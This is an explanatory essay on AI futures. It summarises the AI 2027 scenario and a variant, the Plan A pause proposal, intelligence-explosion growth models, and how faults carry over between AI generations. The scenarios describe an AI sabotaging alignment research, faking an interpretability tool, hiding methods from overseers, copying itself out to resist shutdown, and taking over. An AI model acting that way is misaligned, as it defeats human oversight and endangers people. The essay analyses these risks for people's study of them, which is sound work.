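By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. But Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but graders could catch dishonesty only in answers they could check. Agent-4 comes to seek more AI research and more influence for itself, and treats the company's rules as obstacles.

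OpenBrain's safety researchers have only indirect evidence of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover, but they also raise false alarms. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do, with DeepCent only two months behind.

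### If the committee votes to continue

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it slightly, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment, and relies on it to design its successor. Agent-4 then has the same problem its makers had, how to get a more capable system to adopt the intended aims, but it has far more research labour to spend on it. Within about two months it builds Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

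Agent-5 wins people's trust by being useful. It also builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which passes every test but wrongly reports that those thoughts are harmless. Senior officials come to depend on its advice. *AI 2027* puts humanity's last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, when the economy is booming and most people are optimistic.

In 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own government to fear the other country and let AI direct a huge build-up of robots and weapons. The two countries make peace a year later and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves its predecessors' aims. In mid-2030 the new system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

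People therefore lose control about two and a half years before they die. Much of what happens in between resembles gradual disempowerment, with comfortable citizens and leaders who still appear to lead, but an AI system has planned it. Agent-4's aims also survive two changes of generation, so value preservation succeeds for the wrong values.

### If the committee votes to slow down

In the other ending, two members change sides and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to communicate in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another because they cannot agree on a story. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the researchers discover that it had largely worked out how to read a neural network's internal reasoning and was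 hiding the method so that it could pass its own aims to its successor.

Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training it to make that reasoning look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would notice if it began to plot. It speeds up research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Researchers read its reasoning to learn which aims each training method produces, then use what they learn to build an aligned Safer-2. Each generation then helps check the next, until OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

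This ending needs much more than two changed votes. The researchers have to catch Agent-4 before it finishes its successor, and Agent-4 has to accept being switched off even though it runs the company's cybersecurity. OpenBrain also needs a big enough lead to spend months on a weaker model. DeepCent catches up anyway, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the President has effectively shut down five other American AI projects and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

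The alignment methods must also keep working on systems far more intelligent than the people who devised them. If the methods failed on the superintelligent Safer-4, the researchers would not find out until it was too late. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and that they would not recommend it as a plan.

The last requirement is a well-behaved committee. It has ten to twenty members, about half of them technology executives and half officials, including the President. They discuss whether the AI should serve all humans or only Americans, and whether to give each member's views equal weight, but mostly avoid deciding. The members' own values survive first, and everyone else's survive only if the committee chooses to respect them. In the story, the committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, but by 2030 AI systems have helped to overthrow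 the Chinese government, and countries are joining a world government under American control.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the committee might later give its power back to democratic institutions or might keep it for good. They compare its position to Agent-4's in the other ending and call both "Conditioners", a term from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, because both can shape everyone who comes after them as they please.

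### If rivals are level and the model resists

In January 2026, a researcher working with the AI Futures Project wrote a variant that changes two of these assumptions. In it, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, which seemed more realistic by then, and Agent-4 resists being removed.

Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI. The American government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and some give it control of weapons.

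Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, so they bargain instead. Elara-3, which is aligned, accepts a secret deal that will eventually give the two misaligned systems three quarters of the resources in space and the United States and its allies the rest. A public treaty accompanies the deal, and enforcing it at first means switching off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Humanity survives but permanently loses most of what it might have had.

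Close competition has mixed effects in this variant. One company releases a model too early, and the model removes a safety check from hospital software, killing four patients. But the President can turn to Elara-3 after shutting down Agent-4, whereas in the original story OpenBrain has to go back to older models. The variant also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government more competent, so we can't attribute its better outcome to competition alone.

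### Plan A

In all these stories, people make their most important decisions while a rival is a month or two behind. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a way to remove that pressure. In its timeline, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Alexander, who also wrote parts of the new scenario, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Companies continue to build and sell AI under a limit on its capabilities, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development at systems about as capable as the best human experts.

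For the next several years, very large numbers of these systems work on alignment. Since they may not be aligned themselves, the plan relies at first on control. The data centres' connections are so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything it does. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one.

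Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the plan has four principles: to buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible (Rodriguez and Cox (2026)). The last principle addresses a danger of delay. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. The plan would therefore have countries destroy the data centres they had built since the agreement began.

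| The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* needs | Plan A relies on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A lead long enough to allow a pause | Both countries slowing down together | One of them hides chips or withdraws |
| Researchers who expose a deceptive model within weeks | Years of research using AI at the level of top human experts | The AI systems do convincing but flawed alignment research |
| A misaligned model that accepts shutdown | Data centres that a model cannot escape | A model finds a weakness or wins over its guards |
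| A small committee that uses its power well | Open research and many competing developers | A government takes over the developers |

Plan A does not try to keep people economically relevant. Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone receives a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work might stop paying them. To address this risk, the plan relies on trustworthy AI advisers to help voters and politicians make better decisions.

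Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy. An aligned system could then refuse to help with a coup, but if people had misjudged the system, they could no longer overrule it by force or reverse the plan, as they could before the handover.

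### The verification problem

The two governments do not trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, they consider similar inspections in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technology. To get a better result in Plan A, the AI Futures Project assumes an unusually wise American president, but it tries to portray China realistically. It argues that a country losing the race would have good reason to accept an enforced tie.

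Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Devices to monitor what those chips are doing would take another one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and monitoring would add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

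The other 1.5 percent limits how long the plan can last. A country with two million advanced chips could hide 30,000 of them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Because research would be open, the secret project could copy every published advance, and it could catch up while the public projects were paused. Kokotajlo says that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. That is hard to reconcile with Alexander's explanation that hidden chips, better technology and the risk of the agreement collapsing make it necessary to finish within a decade or two.

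Data centres are also easier to inspect than many other things the agreement would have to cover. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify agreements on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Plan A also needs inspectors in the special economic zones where robots build factories, because otherwise one country could grow fast enough to overpower the other. Inspectors can count chips and find out how a company trained a model, but they cannot check the model's aims as directly.

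Open research would help with that last problem. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should share "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could check their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this part of the plan because openness would help people identify and stop dangerous practices.

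### Whether anyone could pause

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI development untenable. He argued that other companies would continue if one stopped, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause. It thought AI progress was unlikely to stall, and worried that faster progress would leave governments much less time to prepare. These positions are compatible if a pause depends on rivals pausing too, but then the option is of little use without a way to verify that they have.

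Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. That would greatly weaken Amodei's main objection to acting alone, but if Kokotajlo is wrong, the United States could lose the lead that gave China a reason to negotiate.

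*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than Plan A. It proposes a treaty that would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely. It admits that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

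Plan S is the AI Futures Project's version of a complete stop. The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that the team has some sympathy for Plan S but fears that no treaty would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after about thirty years. On this reasoning, it is better to build superintelligence while an agreement holds than in a chaotic race after it fails.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that an American government convinced that superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous would leave the technology with private companies. Taking over the companies would be easier to explain to angry voters than a treaty with China. It would also undo the plan's attempt to spread power and leave something much closer to the committee in *AI 2027*.

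Another objection is that the handover would need AI systems good enough at philosophy to help people decide which values their successors should have, and such systems might be very difficult to make. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

The team does not expect governments to follow its advice. It puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even with such a plan there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers Plan A because he considers the alternatives worse.

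### How the dates have moved

The team chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for AGI in its forecast, though it thought a later date was more likely overall. Co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for AI that could do all of a leading company's programming. In July 2025, the team pushed back its median for that milestone by a year and a half. A year later, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

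Some things have happened sooner than in the story, where the leading company, OpenBrain, earns $35 billion in 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at nearly three times that rate by July, so at least one of them was ahead of OpenBrain.

The plot of *AI 2027* depends more on how fast AI improves than on when the explosion starts. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything in about a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If it took ten weeks, DeepCent's two-month lag would span most of the explosion, and the committee might never get to vote. If it took five years, researchers could spend many months examining Agent-4 before anyone had to decide whether to trust its successor.

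## Whether automating AI research would cause an explosion

Whether an intelligence explosion would start, and how long it would last, depends on how much faster AI improves once it does its own research. To study this, AI researchers have adapted a simple model from economists who study innovation.

### The growth model

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If a better method lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, *A* has doubled. Let *L* stand for the research labour that goes into improving the software. The rate of improvement is then

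*dA*/*dt* = *k* · *A*^(1−*β*) · *L*^*λ*.

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is zero, the same workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. The higher *β* is, the faster those percentage gains shrink.

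Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used this model in September to study what happens after full automation. Their co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, but also OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. They assume that once AI does all the research, *L* is proportional to *A*, since better software gives a company more researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. If we replace *L* with a multiple of *A* and divide both sides by *A*, the growth rate of the software becomes

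(1/*A*) · *dA*/*dt* = *K* · *A*^(*λ*−*β*),

where *K* is another constant. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows down. The returns to research effort, *r*, are defined as *λ*/*β*, so the dividing line is *r* = 1.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. With *λ* = 0.75, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.84 times as long as the last. With *λ* = 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and each takes about 1.07 times as long.

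| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if *r* = 1.5 | Months needed if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Tenth | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| All ten together | 31 | 84 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in both cases, but they take seven years in the second case instead of two and a half.

In the first case, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many would fit into about 38 months. That cannot happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware can run only so fast, and any program needs some minimum computation. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, and say nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

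Progress could be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, which implies a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If full automation suddenly made the workforce a thousand times larger, progress would be about 16 times as fast with a *λ* of 0.4. With *r* at 0.8, the pace would then decline, but it would not halve until the software had improved another thousandfold. Automating tasks one at a time would spread this burst of progress over a longer period.

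### Estimating the returns to research effort

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so estimates of *r* come from the period when people did the work. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, *r* is the number of times the software doubled for each doubling of the workforce. Suppose training methods become twice as efficient every year, and the field has to double its workforce every eighteen months to keep this up. The software then doubles 1.5 times in the time the workforce doubles once, so *r* is 1.5. After automation, one doubling of the software would be enough to double the workforce, which is more growth than a steady rate of improvement requires, so progress would accelerate.

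In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

This figure comes from averaging the three subfields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, so the pace increases tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time better software now takes to double training efficiency.

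The estimates are very uncertain, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with an *r* below 1. An average *λ* of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra researchers get in one another's way. One possible reason is that companies were buying far more chips in the same years. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind modern language models, help mainly at large scale, so the estimates may overstate the researchers' contribution by including gains that depended on the chips.

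The speed of an explosion depends on more than *r*. If we halve both exponents, *r* stays at about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months instead of 17.

Other errors could make the true *r* higher. Models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and most estimates leave out gains from later training. They also treat a better model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers, but perhaps no number of mediocre scientists could replace a brilliant one. Finally, the estimates measure software quality by how cheaply a company can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how cheaply the company can run one.

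### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that intelligence would grow so fast for so long, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not offer nearly enough evidence for it. Chalmers's argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, and Thorstad sees several reasons to expect less.

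His best evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the same is true of AI research, each generation of AI researchers will face harder problems than the one before.

The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find through *β*, and the chip figures do not count against an explosion when we put them into it. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort produced almost five doublings of density, which implies an *r* of nearly 5. This comparison favors the case for an explosion, because the research effort in Bloom's figures includes spending on equipment as well as people. Still,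 *r* is above 1 in this example, and diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if they bring it below 1.

Thorstad also argued that enormous increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. This objection depends partly on the scale used. In chess ratings, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale, which makes "orders of magnitude more intelligent" hard to test. The model avoids this problem by tracking only how much research the improved systems can do.

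Thorstad's scepticism therefore applies most strongly to the claim that AI would produce a mind thousands of times greater than a human one. Chan and colleagues call it an explosion if AI compresses years of progress into months, which could happen without such a mind. Thorstad's other objections are that progress may stop at a bottleneck or run into physical limits. Everyone agrees that physical limits exist, but bottlenecks are harder to assess because the simple model leaves them out.

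### Chips, data and time

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow automated research: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that take a fixed amount of time.

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a useful experiment has to be one hundredth the size of the training run it is meant to improve. If better software doubles what a company's chips can do, the company will plan a training run twice as large, and useful experiments will have to double in size too. Its chips can then run only as many experiments as before, however many AI researchers it has. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion under these conditions.

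Experiments may not need to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to make these predictions. But some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and small experiments may become less informative as the difference in size grows. Only detailed records of how companies use their chips, which few outsiders have seen, could show which effect is stronger. Aschenbrenner expected 100 million AI researchers to speed up progress only tenfold because they would share a supply of chips, but he could not have known how much sharing would reduce their benefit.

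Data present a similar problem. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn partly from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can change a training method and measure whether it works better. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

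Even a few tasks that AI cannot do might limit how much research speeds up. Suppose AI makes 95 percent of research a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole would then be about 17 times faster. Even with faster AI, it could never be more than 20 times faster, because the human part would still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In a mathematical analysis in July 2026, Davidson and three economists found that an explosion could get past this limit if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

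The largest training runs take three months or more. In the illustration with an *r* of 1.5, every doubling after the fifth takes less than three months. A company that had to train a new model from scratch for each doubling would fall behind the illustration's schedule before the software had improved fortyfold. It might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with a shorter run.

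### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from the few companies doing the research that could start an explosion. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the number of lines and ignores their quality. In March, the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its latest model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was too high. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that each researcher is more than twice as productive.

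AI has improved fastest at tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, its best model made the code run three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic advised readers not to rely on the absolute figure, because it depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

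In a harder test in July 2026, METR had AI agents work on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. People had already found most of the easy gains. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents using the best two models sped up the training by only about 1 and 1.5 percent. The contest's organiser thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable but that most amounted to adjusting settings. Companies have since released stronger models, but AI research at the frontier looks more like this contest than like Anthropic's test, because frontier researchers have also taken the easy gains.

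Choosing what to work on may be the last part of research to be automated. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from a best of 51 percent five months earlier. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

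Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, the trend stalls because good judgement does not come from more chips and data, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work but people still choose the direction and judge the results, so the remaining human tasks limit the pace. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future, and has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In the third, AI systems build their successors without human help, and progress depends on how much computing power they have. Clark told Axios in May that he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

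In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1 percent. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of their ratings, but the rise is too large to dismiss. Still, this level of automation would not cause an explosion on its own. By Amdahl's law, doing a quarter of the work instantly and the rest at the old speed would raise the overall pace by only about a third.

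Anthropic's pace seems to have risen by more than that. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, mainly by helping people rather than working alone. Faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress during the next year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

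The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence matters most.

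A new method can also speed up progress without any automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI ability and found that three began to rise faster at about the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. It gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies had recently been training them for.

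Even if the pace really doubled, *r* would still be unknown. AI assistants could make Anthropic's staff twice as fast without speeding them up any further after that. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next one enough to sustain the acceleration without more people or chips. Anthropic was still adding computing power during the period METR studied. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

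### The change in OpenAI's pretraining

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

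In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A self-improving system might produce a bend like this, but so might several ordinary causes.

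Pachocki attributed the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. A LessWrong user argued similarly in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model completed around March 2026 put two years of research into use at once. If so, the line is steep because the company was catching up, and it may flatten once it has caught up. Others have questioned the measurement. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have distorted the earlier part of the curve.

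The sevenfold figure is also limited to pretraining loss, so it doesn't show how much faster AI as a whole was improving. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains by learning to reason, which accounted for much of OpenAI's progress before 2026, so the old line makes the earlier years look slower than they were.

Pachocki's stronger argument for an explosion is an analogy with mathematics, where he had watched his company's models go from little success to solving one open problem after another. He thought a similarly rapid series of discoveries about pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so the need for chips and time might slow progress. But he noted that researchers in the field have often overlooked simple insights for years, and an AI that found several of them would not need to wait for larger data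 centres.

### What speed means for control

A fast explosion would leave people less time for decisions that do not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers could help leaders understand their options sooner, but a parliament would still need time to debate and inspectors to reach a data centre.

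The growth model leaves out what AI systems want and whom they obey. The same value of *r* could apply to obedient AI researchers working for a president, misaligned ones waiting for a chance to take over, or a company that shares everything it learns. A high *r* is therefore compatible with either a takeover or continued human direction, and a low *r* would not guarantee that humans keep control. People could still lose their influence gradually over several decades, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or a slow-moving company could build a single system that its staff could not restrain.

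It might be possible to stop an explosion even if *r* is high, because *r* describes what would happen if a company kept giving AI researchers chips and permission to use them. An explosion driven by software would take place largely in existing data centres, where the owners could cut the power or reassign the chips, at least until an AI system escaped or persuaded them not to. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular research projects and to limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. He expects AI to help with that work, but not fast enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining as much as possible. Competition makes such limits hard to accept, and is why Anthropic wants a pause that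 rivals could verify.

The best time to impose a limit would be before anyone could be sure it was needed. In the illustration with an *r* of 1.5, the first five doublings take about 22 months and the next five take nine. A government that waited until the fifth doubling to be sure of the trend would have nine months before the software improved another 32-fold.

Even experts with unusual access can find it hard to tell how far the process has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. With those figures, outsiders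 could estimate *r* much more reliably and see whether a shortage of chips was holding the process back.

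## Whether human control can last through successive generations of AI

METR and other auditors examine one generation of models at a time. In an intelligence explosion, each generation would design the next, so people would keep control only if whatever made one generation trustworthy carried over to its successors.

### A chain of trusted models

The optimistic scenarios, including Plan A and the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, share a plan for keeping human control. People start with a model about as capable as they are and check it until they trust it. That model helps them train and test a slightly more capable one, which then helps with the one after that.

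Under this plan, each checker is only a little less capable than the model it checks, so no human has to judge a superintelligence unaided. A trusted model could also read every line of code and every training record, which would take human staff far too long.

The opposing worry is that small faults will build up until nobody understands them. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned model could also "poison" the development of its successors.

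A model could pass on a fault to its successor without trying to sabotage it. Suppose a model has learned to favor results that score well over results that are true. When it designs tests for its successor, it chooses ones that are easy to score well on. The successor picks up a slightly stronger form of the same preference and designs the next set of tests. After several rounds, the tests may be so complicated that no person can see what is wrong with them. A model that was trying to preserve its own aims would make this worse.

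### How small faults add up

A simple model shows how reliable each step would have to be. Suppose each generation keeps the intended aims with probability *p*, and lost aims never come back. The chance that *n* generations in a row keep them is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, the aims are more likely than not to have been lost by the fourteenth generation, and the chance that they last through twenty is about 0.36.

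A check that catches and corrects 80 percent of faults lowers the chance of an uncaught fault in each generation from 5 percent to 1 percent, and raises the chance of getting through all twenty generations without one to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. This assumes the check is independent, meaning that whatever causes a fault does not also cause the check to miss it. A second check helps only if it finds faults that the first one misses.

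| Checks on each generation | Chance of an uncaught fault | Chance that twenty generations keep the aims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20 | 36% |
| One check that catches 80 percent of faults | 1 in 100 | 82% |
| Two such checks with unrelated blind spots | 1 in 500 | 96% |
| Two such checks with identical blind spots | 1 in 100 | 82% |

Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they would likely change from one generation to the next. Optimists expect the risk to fall as AI systems get better at alignment research. If the chance of a fault started at 5 percent and halved with each generation, the aims would survive all twenty generations with a probability of about 0.90, even without checks. Pessimists expect alignment to get harder as models become more capable. If the chance of a fault instead grew by a tenth with each generation, the probability would be only about 0.04. Much of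 the disagreement about the plan is therefore over whether AI's skill at alignment will improve faster than the problem gets harder.

The model is also too pessimistic because it treats every loss as permanent. If people had a one-in-five chance in each generation of finding and repairing an inherited fault, the probability that the aims are intact would settle at about 80 percent instead of falling towards zero. But people can only make repairs while the AI systems let them, which is MIRI's point about the first critical try.

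### When the checker shares the fault

AI systems would have to do most of the checking, since people could not keep up with the work. A company would probably use its own models, which it trusts and can run cheaply. Those models would have been trained on much of the same data as the model being checked, with similar methods, and perhaps on the same badly designed exercises. If training had taught the new model to accept a poor excuse for breaking a rule, the checker might accept it too.

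Even partial overlap makes the checker much less effective. Suppose the checker shares the cause of 40 percent of faults and misses all of those, but still catches 80 percent of the rest. It then catches only 48 percent of all faults, and the chance of getting through twenty generations falls from 82 percent to 59 percent. The company might not notice the difference, because its records would not include the faults the checker missed.

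A company could use a checker with a different background, but this usually involves a trade-off. An older model is less likely to share a new fault, but it may not be able to follow its successor's work, and the successor may have inherited the fault from it. Another developer's model is more independent, although the two companies may use similar training methods. People have very different blind spots from AI systems, but they are slow and understand less of the research with every generation. Another way to avoid the problem is to limit which computers a model can reach, which works whatever the model's aims are, provided that it can't get around the limits.

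### Claude agents as alignment researchers

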